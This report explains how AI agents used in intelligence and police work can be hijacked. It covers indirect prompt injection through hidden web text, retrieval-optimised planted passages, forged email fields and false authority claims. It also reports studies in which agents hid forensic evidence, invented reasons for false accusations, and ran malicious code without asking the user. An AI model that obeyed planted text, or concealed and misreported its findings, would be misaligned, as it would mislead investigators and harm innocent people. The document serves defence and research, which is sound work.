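# Prompt injection and data poisoning against AI agents in intelligence and police work

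## What do AI agents do in intelligence and police work, and where can they be attacked?

Prompt injection and data poisoning are two ways to attack software that runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In a prompt injection, someone gives the model instructions that its owner never meant it to follow. In data poisoning, someone plants false or crafted material in the data that the model learns from or looks things up in. Any organisation that uses such software must consider both attacks, but intelligence services and police forces have particular reason to, because much of what they read comes from the people they are investigating, and they are starting to use AI for some of that reading.

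### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. On its own, the model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or look up a number plate. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal without anyone telling it each one. It acts by writing a tool call, which is a request for an ordinary program to do something, such as search a database, open a page or send a message. The program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead.

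The context window is all the text the model can read at one moment, including its standing instructions, the user's request, documents and the results of earlier tool calls. Its size is limited, and the papers of a large case far exceed it. Retrieval works around this limit by finding stored passages relevant to a question and adding them to the window before the model answers. Agent memory similarly lets the agent store notes in one session and read them in later ones.

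In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types instructions meant to override those its developer gave it. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material the agent will read, so that it follows them as if they came from its user. Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data a model learns from, or in the data an agent searches or keeps in memory. Direct injection requires access to the system as a user, so for a police force the risk comes mostly from insiders. Indirect injection and data poisoning require only a way to get text into the data that the model or agent uses.

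### What agencies have said they use

Most of the software that agencies call AI is not an agent in this sense. A tool that transcribes a recording or summarises a document performs one step, and a person decides what happens next. The difference matters for security because a subverted summariser can mislead its reader, but a subverted agent can also take actions. It is therefore useful to know whether each system chooses its own steps and whether anyone uses it on real cases yet, though agencies are often vague about both.

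On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech that the agency had had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says the AI wrote the report with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous". None of the three outlets reported what the document was about, what material went into it or which steps the software chose for itself, so these descriptions could fit a model that was given a folder of cables and summarised them. The speech is decent evidence that the CIA has let a model write a whole product,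 but weak evidence that an agent has searched for intelligence on its own.

The Decoder described the 300 as projects the CIA had tested, in areas such as data processing and translation, so the figure doesn't show how many of them analysts rely on every day.

Ellis's plans point more clearly towards agents. He expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor and "in coming years" according to Defense One. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends, but Ellis insisted that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The part of the plan that is plainly about agents is further off. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Still, CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology,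 as reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

Osiris, a system the CIA built, summarises large amounts of open-source intelligence (material from publicly available sources such as websites and social media) for officers. All 18 agencies in the US intelligence community (IC) already use it, according to *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*, a trade-press article (Collins, 2026). Despite its title, the article describes nothing about Osiris that would make it an agent.

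British policing has the most detailed public plans, but the tools forces use now are fairly modest. *New inquiry* (2026), which the Home Affairs Committee published when it opened an inquiry into police technology, lists the triage of non-emergency calls, note taking, transcription, and scripts that copy data from crime reports into police databases. The scripts act by themselves but follow a fixed sequence. Some forces also use predictive tools. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* describes one at West Yorkshire Police that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. The tool takes no action based on the score.

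The UK government launched PoliceAI (also written Police.AI), a national centre, in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. Its announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promised pilots in up to ten forces during 2026-27 to help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, followed by a roll-out to every force in 2027. (Disclosure is the duty to identify and hand over material that the defence is entitled to see.) The government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists "case file assistants", "disclosure assistants" and a full exploration of Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, for the centre's first year. An "assistant" could be a button that summarises a file, or a program that searches the whole case and decides what to open next. Tools to analyse data from mobile phones are further off. Forces and the US company Palantir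 are developing them, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

Europol, the EU's police agency, has pursued AI since 2021, and Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reconstructs the programme from internal documents. Europol has two systems in use. EU Cares, deployed in October 2023, downloads reports of child abuse images from a US clearing house, checks them against Europol's own records and passes them on to national police in near real time. A specialised unit uses the other, a commercial face-recognition program called NeoFace Watch. A 2023 roadmap names 25 further models that Europol might build, for tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken. EU Cares does more without human involvement than most police tools, but like them it follows fixed steps, and none of the systems in the investigation is a language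 model that chooses what to do. Europol's plans for 2026 include more capacity for open-source intelligence and for ODIN, a test environment where it develops and trains models on data from real operations (Europol, 2025).

In the United States, the named tools mostly write reports. Police1's *AI in Policing*, a press release that should be read with caution, lists Axon's Draft One and Truleo's Field Notes, which both turn body-camera recordings into a draft for the officer to correct, and Caseify, which also takes scanned documents and images. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, cut report-writing time by 67% with Draft One, but police in Anchorage tried it, found no significant saving and declined to adopt it. These are one-step tools used on live cases. Much less information is available about investigative agents in US police forces. StateScoop reported that a Georgetown University lab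 has started a public tracker of AI in US criminal justice, which may eventually provide more.

On the public record, true agents in this work are mostly still planned, but that record is incomplete. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* (2026) reports that the force acknowledges "limited use" of a large language model, with a person reviewing outputs before use, but withholds detailed use cases to protect sensitive capability. Intelligence services withhold far more. Agents can also appear without anyone deciding to build one. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* notes that Northumbria University researchers who mapped police AI are now studying what they call the chaining of AI systems. If one tool's output becomes the next tool's input, a series of harmless one-step programs can start to act like a multi-step program. The public record may also miss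 unauthorised use. The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, has received referrals about officers who allegedly used AI outside their force's policy, and has two investigations of possible gross misconduct under way.

### Why investigators are unusually exposed

*ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to collect and interpret information they cannot reach themselves. The service recruits sources with access to foreign governments, photographs missile sites and intercepts the messages of people plotting attacks. An agency that uses AI delegates part of this work again, to software. Much of the raw material passes through the hands of the people the agency wants to understand.

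Police work also relies on text that suspects and other outsiders may have written. A seized phone holds messages the suspect wrote or received. A tip comes from a stranger, who may be a witness, a rival or a relative of the suspect. Leaked files have passed through at least one person with a motive, and suspects control what their own websites say. Body-camera reports draw on the words of anyone speaking near the camera.

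A shop that uses AI to answer customers' emails will also receive some hostile ones, but it can block a suspicious email unread and lose a sale at worst. An investigator who did the same might throw away evidence. The least trustworthy material is often what the case depends on, and the law may require someone to go through it. Under current British rules, officers write a summary by hand for every file that could be relevant, and an average fraud case now contains over 4 million documents, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Ministers want to change the law so that software can do much of this work. They have a good case, since nobody can read 4 million documents. But no human will then read most of the material, so detectives may never see a page they would have found odd.

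Some sources are more exposed than others, because an adversary has to expect a machine to read the material to plant something useful in it. Computer Weekly reports that Europol copied more than 60 million messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police broke into in 2020. EncroChat's users thought nobody was listening, so they had little reason to plant anything for a police model to find. Someone who expects a raid next month could do so, as could anyone who has a website or can call the police. The British government is paying for AI that transcribes emergency and non-emergency calls, where the caller supplies the words.

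Publicity has the same effect. PoliceAI has promised a public register of what each police tool does, which is good for accountability but also lets suspects learn which tools will read their files. Europol made roughly this argument when it refused to release its impact assessments, saying that the details could give criminals an advantage. The argument is convenient for an agency that dislikes scrutiny, but it has some merit. However, government press releases already disclose that police use AI on seized data, and an adversary may not need to know much more than that.

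### Data, model and actions

An agent can be compromised in three places, which are worth distinguishing because different people are in charge of each.

The first point of attack is the data the agent reads, searches or remembers, from web pages to its own notes. Indirect injection and much data poisoning enter here. Police data is also poor for innocent reasons, which makes planted material harder to spot. Computer Weekly found that 48.3% of the 205,728 reports a German federal agency received in 2024 from the US clearing house that also feeds EU Cares had no relevance under criminal law. Those reports were not necessarily false, but they give an idea of how much irrelevant material arrives from outside in a normal year.

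The second place an agent can be attacked is its model. A fault in what the model has learned can persist even when every document in the case is genuine. *Police.AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that partial or incorrect police records could accidentally "poison" training data. An adversary could try to do the same on purpose, and some agencies are clearly exposed to this. In 2021 Europol set out to train seven models on EncroChat data, which was text written by suspected criminals. Europol paused the work after the EU's data protection supervisor intervened, and it never used the models in operations. Its plans for ODIN follow the same general idea, but in a controlled environment. Attacks on the model also include backdoors, which are trained behaviours that stay hidden until a chosen trigger appears.

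The third place an agent can be attacked is its actions, meaning its tool calls and their consequences. A summariser takes hardly any actions, and the text it produces does damage only if a person believes it. An agent that can query an intelligence database and email another force can do harm before anyone reads its output. Most serious attacks start in the data or the model and do their damage through the actions, so a defender can try to stop them at either point.

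Responsibilities are also split in British policing. PoliceAI will test models for accuracy and bias, but the UK government has ruled out having it assess cyber security, which stays with a separate body, the Police Digital Service. Individual forces will run most of the models, and their chief officers are accountable for how staff use them.

### A fraud unit's agent

The example below is entirely invented, but it makes the later questions easier to follow. It assumes AI agents have more autonomy than any police force has publicly claimed.

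A police fraud unit is investigating a firm that sold investors shares in shipping containers. Many of the containers may not exist. Officers have seized laptops, phones and the firm's mail server, which together hold about 4 million documents. The unit has an agent with the following parts.

| Part | What it is for | Who shapes its content | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Opens public pages, including the firm's own site | Anyone, the suspects included | Data |
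| Seized documents | Supplies passages through retrieval | Mostly the suspects | Data |
| Case database | Holds people, accounts and earlier cases | Police staff, often from what witnesses and suspects told them | Data |
| Notes | Carry findings from one session to the next | The agent | Data |
| Language model | Chooses each step and writes the text | The vendor, and the force if it trains the model further | Model |
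| Draft report | Sets out findings for the detective | The agent, then the detective | Actions |
| Outgoing requests | Ask other agencies for information | The agent, within the unit's rules | Actions |

The agent may send routine requests by itself, such as asking the tax authority for a company's filings or asking another force whether it has an open case. The detective must approve any request for bank records before the agent sends it.

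On Monday the detective asks where the investors' money went after it reached the firm's main account. The agent searches the seized documents and retrieves forty passages, including a series of large, regular invoices from a second company for "container maintenance". It then opens the second company's website, finds a director's name, and looks him up in the case database, where he appears in a complaint from three years earlier that produced no result. The agent writes a note recording the name, the complaint and the invoice numbers, and sends the tax authority a request for the second company's filings. Each step is a tool call that the agent chose after reading the result of the previous one.

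The filings arrive on Wednesday. The agent starts a new session with an empty context window and reads its notes to resume its work. The filings show that the second company has declared no staff and no premises, which is strange for a business that maintains containers. The agent searches the seized mail for the director's name, finds him discussing the invoices with the firm's owner, and adds that to the notes.

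By Friday the agent has drafted a six-page report. It says that about a third of the investors' money went to a company that seems to have done no work, and it cites a document number for each claim. About three hundred passages have gone through the agent's context window during the week. The detective opens the eleven documents cited in the draft, corrects a date, removes a sentence that the emails don't fully support, and sends the report to the prosecutor.

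## How does text in a web page or document take over an agent?

During its week on the invented container case, the fraud unit's agent read about three hundred passages, many of them written by the suspects. Any passage could have contained a sentence meant for the agent rather than the detective, which is enough for an indirect prompt injection. The term "prompt injection" dates to 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The indirect form goes back to Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), who showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could compromise a real application through the documents it reads, without typing into it.

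### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose the director of the maintenance company expects the police to take an interest in him. He adds a paragraph to his company's website, addressed to any AI system that opens the page. He writes it as if it came from whoever is running the enquiry, and uses it to instruct the system to leave the company out of its findings. He doesn't need access to police computers or to know which force will investigate.

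On Monday the agent opens the site and receives the text of the page, as the detective wants it to.

The director's paragraph enters the context window as part of one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), along with the unit's rules, the detective's question and the forty passages about invoices. This causes trouble because nothing in the context window enforces a boundary between instructions and data, as Choi, Kim and colleagues point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

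The model then computes what should come next. If its training works, it treats the paragraph as part of the page's content and may warn the detective about it. If not, it follows the paragraph's instructions as though they came from the detective, skipping the database search for the director's name or writing a tool call that the paragraph describes. The program that carries out tool calls can't detect the hijacking, because a hijacked request has the same form as a legitimate one. The paragraph also stays in the context window, where it can influence every later step of the session.

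### Why labels don't hold

Special markers in the context window show the model which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool. Companies train their models to follow instructions from the developer and the user, and to use text from tools only as information. An outsider normally can't alter these markers. But the markers only influence the model's next token, as the rest of the text does, and nothing forces the model to act on them.

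Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how much influence the markers have. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to real conversations in which they had relabelled the user's words as tool output, and found that how the text sounded mattered far more than its label. In all four models, the classifier still identified the relabelled words mostly as user text, with an average probability between 76% and 88%.

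This seems to affect behaviour too. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command looked least like user text to the model, and 70% when it looked most like user text.

In a related experiment, researchers forged the working notes that some models write before they answer. The forged notes succeeded 61% of the time in a chat setting. When another model reworded them, keeping the argument but removing the style, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, so the model appears to continue from the notes as if they were its own, without evaluating the argument.

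The rewording experiment is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because the link between the classifier's readings and the attack rate could have other explanations. Ye and colleagues measured internal activity in only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and leave larger ones to future work. Their attacks with forged notes succeeded against bigger commercial models, but those results can't show what happened inside the models.

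### What the model reads and the detective doesn't

If the director printed his paragraph in the middle of his home page, a detective who opened the site would see it. He can hide it from the detective because people look at the picture that a browser or PDF viewer draws from the raw file of a page or document, while many agents receive text from the file itself.

The simplest way to hide text is to make it white on a white background. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden text, reports that people have found this in academic papers. An author can also make the letters tiny or fully transparent, or place an image over them. Web pages can also contain comments and metadata that browsers never display. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes a similar problem with comments in the instruction files that people install to teach an agent a new task. The model receives these comments, but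 a reviewer who reads the formatted version doesn't see them.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), which looks at hidden text on the code-sharing site GitHub, notes that invisible characters can spell out a whole message. Models' software often keeps these characters as separate tokens, but the model may not work out what they spell. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) therefore tests models with different amounts of help, from no hint to a full explanation of the code.

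People who plant instructions often hide them from human readers. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers, and confirmed more than 15,000 planted instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and styling concealed many of the rest. The researchers then tested 13 models on pages containing such instructions. When the models received plain text extracted from the page, they complied in up to 8% of trials, and the smaller models complied most often. When they received the page with its structure intact, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

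The structure probably helps because it lets the model see that a sentence came from a comment and not from the body of the page. Police software that has to search 4 million documents in dozens of formats has good reason to reduce files to plain text, but doing so removes that information. However, these percentages describe crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues searched for nearly 4,000 known phrases, and 54 templates account for 95% of what they found, so their sample would not include a carefully worded paragraph by someone trying to avoid prison.

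Choi and colleagues found that some browsing agents discard invisible content before the model receives the page. Hiding text is also risky for the director, because a detective who finds a concealed message to police software on a suspect's website will want to know why it is there.

### A formal definition

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, gives a definition that a security engineer could test. Ge writes the agent's behaviour as a function f(x, s), which takes an input x and the state s of the system, and returns a sequence of tool calls. The attacker replaces x with

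x′ = x ‖ δ

where δ is the planted instruction and ‖ means that the second text joins on to the first. This counts as a prompt injection attack if f(x′, s) differs from f(x, s), and if at least one tool call in f(x′, s) lies outside the set of calls that the agent has authority to make.

For the fraud unit, the authorised set includes searching the seized documents and asking the tax authority for a company's filings, but not requesting bank records without the detective's approval. If the director's paragraph led the agent to send such a request, that would fall under Ge's definition.

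The definition is useful because it replaces a vague worry about manipulation with a specific question: whether a call is on the list of those authorised for the task. Ge concedes that nobody can write that list in full for a task described in ordinary language, and proposes that a second model judge whether each risky call fits the original task.

A bigger problem is that the definition misses any attack that changes only the agent's answer. The director would get what he wanted if the agent made the usual searches and requests, all of them on the list of expected tool calls, and then left his company out of Friday's report. Ge covers corrupted answers separately, as the poisoning of a shared knowledge base from which agents retrieve entries. But the same planted sentence would then count as an attack if it were in the seized documents and not if it were on a website, although the damage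 to the report would be identical. This gap is serious for intelligence work because the product is usually an assessment, and a wrong one can do harm even if every tool call is on the list.

Choi and colleagues use a broader test. They write I for the instructions, T for the data that the agent has good reason to trust, U for the untrusted data and, in simplified notation, a for the attacker's text. An instruction injection succeeds when

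LLM(I, (T, U ‖ a)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ a, (T, U))

An attacker's text has taken over an agent when the model produces almost the same output as it would if that text had been among its instructions. The output includes both the final answer and the tool calls, so a report that omits the director without saying so would count as a takeover.

### Planted text has to be found

The director's website is an easy case for an attacker because the agent opened it by name. A planted email is harder, because the agent must first retrieve it from among 4 million documents, and it retrieved only forty passages on Monday. Chang, Bao and colleagues complain in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026) that earlier studies mostly skipped this step. Some had the user ask about the "latest email" and made the malicious email the latest one. Others searched a collection that held only one malicious text.

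Retrieval systems usually look for passages similar to the question. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The system then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A passage that consists of orders to an AI system ranks low because it isn't about container maintenance or anything else a detective would ask about.

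Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 standard collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Without preparation, the malicious text never appeared there. Copying the question to the front of the text helped somewhat, but on one collection this worked only about 20% of the time.

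They then let a program search for a short string of tokens that, placed in front of the malicious text, would pull it as close as possible to the expected question. Five to ten tokens were enough for near-certain retrieval on seven of the collections. On two harder ones, about fifteen tokens usually brought the rate above 80%. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question. To complete the demonstration, they planted a text that told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question, and most of the 11 models they tried did so once retrieval had delivered it. (This is an attack on the answer alone, of the kind that Ge's first definition leaves out.)

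A prepared attacker can often get past this obstacle, but he has to make two guesses. He has to anticipate the question, which is easy for a fraudster who knows that someone will eventually ask where the money went. He also needs a fair idea of which embedding model the police use. A string that Chang and colleagues prepared for one small model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although strings prepared for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models they tested. A public register of police tools could help the attacker if it named the embedding model.

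The malicious text had more trouble reaching the top five when many honest documents closely matched the question, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. A mail server full of real invoices therefore offers some protection on questions about invoices, but much less on an unusual question that few documents cover. But Chang and colleagues allowed their attacker only one planted text per question, while a suspect can put as many as he likes on his own mail server. Malicious text also doesn't have to compete for a place in the top five if the software reads every document in turn, which is roughly what ministers hope it will do for disclosure.

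### Attacks that give no orders

An attacker can also plant false facts for the agent to act on, rather than instructions. Suppose the director's website shows the registration number of a different, healthy company. The agent copies the number into its request to the tax authority and receives filings that show plenty of staff and premises. The page contained no instructions, and a human detective might have made the same mistake. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists such attacks separately from indirect prompt injection and gives false values for financial settings as an example.

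Choi and colleagues study a more peculiar version, which they do count as indirect prompt injection. When an email program hands an agent a message, some fields are trustworthy because the mail system filled them in, such as the sender's address. The body is whatever the sender typed. Punctuation and field names separate one from the other. In their attack, the body of an email contains text laid out to look like the start of a second email from someone else. Ordinary software isn't fooled, because it follows exact rules about where a field ends. A language model works with likelihoods, and Choi and colleagues found that even a rough imitation of the punctuation often misleads it. In the notation above, the attacker's text no longer moves into the instructions I. It moves into the trusted data:

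LLM(I, (T, U ‖ a)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ a, U))

In the fraud case, the director could send the firm's owner an email that ends with text made to look like a second message, from an outside auditor who has inspected the containers. The agent would continue the task the detective set and report what "the auditor" wrote. A detective who opened the email would probably notice its strange ending, but she won't open it unless the draft cites it, and an agent that believes the auditor may drop the line of enquiry.

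Training a model to resist planted instructions does little against data injection. Choi and colleagues tested both instruction and data injections on an agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Only 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, against 49.1% of 108 data injections. Data injection also worked on commercial coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which mistook a stranger for the project's maintainer and ran the stranger's command. These products ask the user's permission first, but the explanation they showed the user was based on the same mistake. The strictest defence in the study, which tracks where every piece of data came from, stopped all the attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

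An attacker can also avoid obvious commands by claiming permission in ordinary business language. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email doesn't look like an attack, and whether it is one depends on whether the head of department really approved the refund.

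Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model generate 4,200 pairs of work emails to an assistant that can send replies. The two emails in a pair differ only in a single clause. In one email, that clause asserts authority, for instance by stating that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it is neutral and might say that an automated reply would be fine.

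They ran all 8,400 emails through two classifiers that Meta built to detect prompt injections, and measured each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen authority email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Random guessing would get 0.5. The older classifier got 0.43 and the newer one 0.59.

This test is slightly unfair because the classifiers saw only the email. Whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user has actually permitted, which can't be determined from the email alone. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want to demonstrate this limitation of such filters, which many products rely on.

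The results for the assistant itself are harder to interpret. When the user had asked only for a summary, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the false authority added only about four percentage points. The model's main weakness was that it went beyond its task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, fell for fewer than 1% of the emails as first written. But when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had another copy of the model rewrite them, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs, at least one version succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The assistant had flagged the original email as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own words.

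An agent that handles a police unit's correspondence would be vulnerable to the same attack. A reply that appears to come from another force could include a fabricated quote from a detective approving a request for bank records.

### Can anyone remove the flaw?

David C's post for the NCSC, published on 8 December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old problem that it superficially resembles. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. An attacker types SQL into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately so that the database never interprets the name as a command, whatever it contains.

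That fix depends on a difference between commands and data that already exists inside the database. David C argues that a language model has no such difference to enforce, because there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking external text more clearly, adds a distinction on top of a technology that doesn't contain one. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, an old term for a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

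Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They consider two situations in which the agent receives the same message and can check the same facts, but the claimed approval is genuine in one and invented by an attacker in the other. Since the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so the agent can become safer only by refusing more legitimate requests.

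The logic is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. A clerk who receives a well-forged letter of approval is in the same position, but can phone the person who supposedly signed it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list digital proof of the sender's identity, a question to the user and a check against outside records as ways to tell the two situations apart, and they acknowledge that their theorem doesn't establish that indistinguishable pairs will always exist. They do claim that attackers can invent new contexts without limit while each check covers only some of them, and that agents with less supervision will meet more cases they can't check. This is fairly encouraging for police forces, because a force can record a detective's approval in its own system and look it up.

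David C argues that the problem lies in how the models work. Better checks wouldn't fix that, but a different kind of model might. Ye and colleagues think that a robust defence needs models that represent the true source of each passage internally, but they leave open how to build one. Such a model would make planted orders much less effective. The forged approval would still be a threat, because a model can correctly identify an email as coming from outside and still treat its contents as true.

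Defence can still help even if both arguments are right. David C recommends marking external text more clearly, monitoring, and above all using ordinary software to limit what the agent can do. Training also helps against familiar attacks, as the 0.2% for GPT-5.2 shows, but there is disagreement about how reassuring such numbers are. Ye and colleagues argue that the models have mostly memorised what known attacks look like. They cite earlier work in which attackers who kept adapting their methods reached close to 100% success against models with near-perfect test scores. The jump from under 1% to 96.7% in the email experiment fits that view. A fraudster who copies an old trick from the internet will probably fail against a current model, but a hostile intelligence service can practise on the same commercial model until something works.

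How much an agency can tolerate then depends on what the agent can do after a successful attack. David C passes on a rule, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level when it processes information from that person. This is sensible for a shop's email assistant, which would lose little by it. In the fraud unit, an agent that had just opened a suspect's email could do no more than the suspect could, so it couldn't search the police database for the director's name. That would block many of the attacks above, but also a good part of what the detective asked for on Monday.

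## What can a hijacked agent be made to do?

Once an agent follows planted text, the attacker can corrupt its answer, make it send a harmful tool call, or get it to leak confidential data. The director of the maintenance company could use these to keep himself out of a report, direct an enquiry at somebody else, and learn who complained about him three years ago. Harmful calls and leaks depend on what the fraud unit has connected to its agent, but he could corrupt a report even if the agent were a summariser with no tools.

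### A corrupted answer

Investigators are used to sources that lie, but Dekens (2026) argues in *When the Source Attacks Back* that AI gives such sources an easier target. In open-source investigation, analysts used to read the material themselves and decide how far to trust it. Now a tool often selects, translates, ranks or summarises it first, so the source only has to influence the tool.

Dekens describes an analyst who has a hundred pages of forum posts, PDFs and chat exports and asks a model for the key people, places and connections. She gets an answer with a timeline and a confidence score. Planted text may have led the model to skip the one post that contradicts the timeline, or to put an unverified claim at the top, and the answer would look as good as one that hadn't been manipulated. Her team could then spend days collecting information on the wrong person.

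Language models also make such mistakes without an attacker's help. But ordinary errors across a hundred summaries should mostly differ from one another, while planted text can make all hundred implicate the same innocent man.

Dekens gives no measurements. Nakajima (2026) tested something similar on an agent that investigates hacked computers, and presented the results in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference. The agent collects evidence through Velociraptor, a program that examines machines over a network. Nakajima played an intruder who leaves an instruction in the settings of a scheduled task, a job that Windows runs at set times. Examiners routinely check these tasks because malware uses them to restart itself, so Velociraptor copied the instruction into its results, where the agent read it. In one demonstration the agent reported finding no threat,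 and in another it flagged a genuine Microsoft update task as malicious and invented reasons why.

Nakajima then measured how often the agent hid the evidence. He used four models and four phrasings of the analyst's request, with 50 attempts for each combination.

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
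| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual question | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

Whether Qwen3-235B hid the evidence depended heavily on how the analyst phrased the request. It never did so when the request demanded an answer in a form with set fields, and almost always did when the request was looser. Nakajima credits the form, which leaves the model little room to change the subject. But the same request also set out steps to follow and listed warning signs, so the test can't separate the effect of the form from the effect of those instructions. An attacker who expected the form could also try to make the model enter a false answer, such as "no" in a field for "suspicious".

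All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. But Nakajima focused on models that an organisation can run on its own computers, because forensic evidence is often too sensitive to send to an outside company. Police forces with the same concern may have to use models weaker than the best commercial ones.

Nakajima found that restricting the agent's permissions stopped it from running dangerous commands, but it could still hide evidence or accuse the wrong program. To corrupt an answer, an attacker only needs a model that reads his text and writes something a person will rely on, such as the one-step summarisers that police already use.

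In the container case, Friday's draft might describe the payments to the maintenance company as ordinary running costs and never name its director. It might name him but leave out the filings that show the company has no staff. Or it might spend two pages on the company's former bookkeeper, who did nothing wrong. The detective opens the eleven documents the draft cites and finds each one supports the sentence that cites it. Citations let her check what the draft contains, but she would have to search the 4 million documents herself to find what is missing.

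An attack like this leaves little evidence. The agent's log shows ordinary searches and an ordinary report. If the unit keeps a copy of everything the agent read, the planted passage is among about three hundred others, and nobody has a reason to look for it. Models also give different answers when asked the same question again, so a detective who notices the gap may put it down to chance.

Sometimes the log contains no instruction, because the attacker planted only false facts. As a defence, Schlichtkrull (2025) proposes that agents check claims against outside evidence and judge how far to trust each source. The fraud unit's agent did something similar on Wednesday, when the tax filings cast doubt on the maintenance invoices.

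### A harmful tool call

An agent with tools can do damage before anyone reads its answer. For the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, published in July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf attacked coding agents while they were checking other people's code for security weaknesses.

Milanov and Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, an open-source library that looks up geographical coordinates. They added a malicious program, along with files that made it look like part of the library's normal security checks. Then they asked an agent to test the library's security. The agent read the files, concluded that the program would help with the test, and ran it on the user's machine without asking the user.

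The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't need to change it for the others. They ran both products in modes where an AI classifier approves commands it rates as safe and refers only the rest to a person. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic made its version of this mode the default on three subscription plans in 2026.

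In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match the source code that supposedly produced it, but both ran the program anyway. This is a worrying sign that more perceptive models may not be safer.

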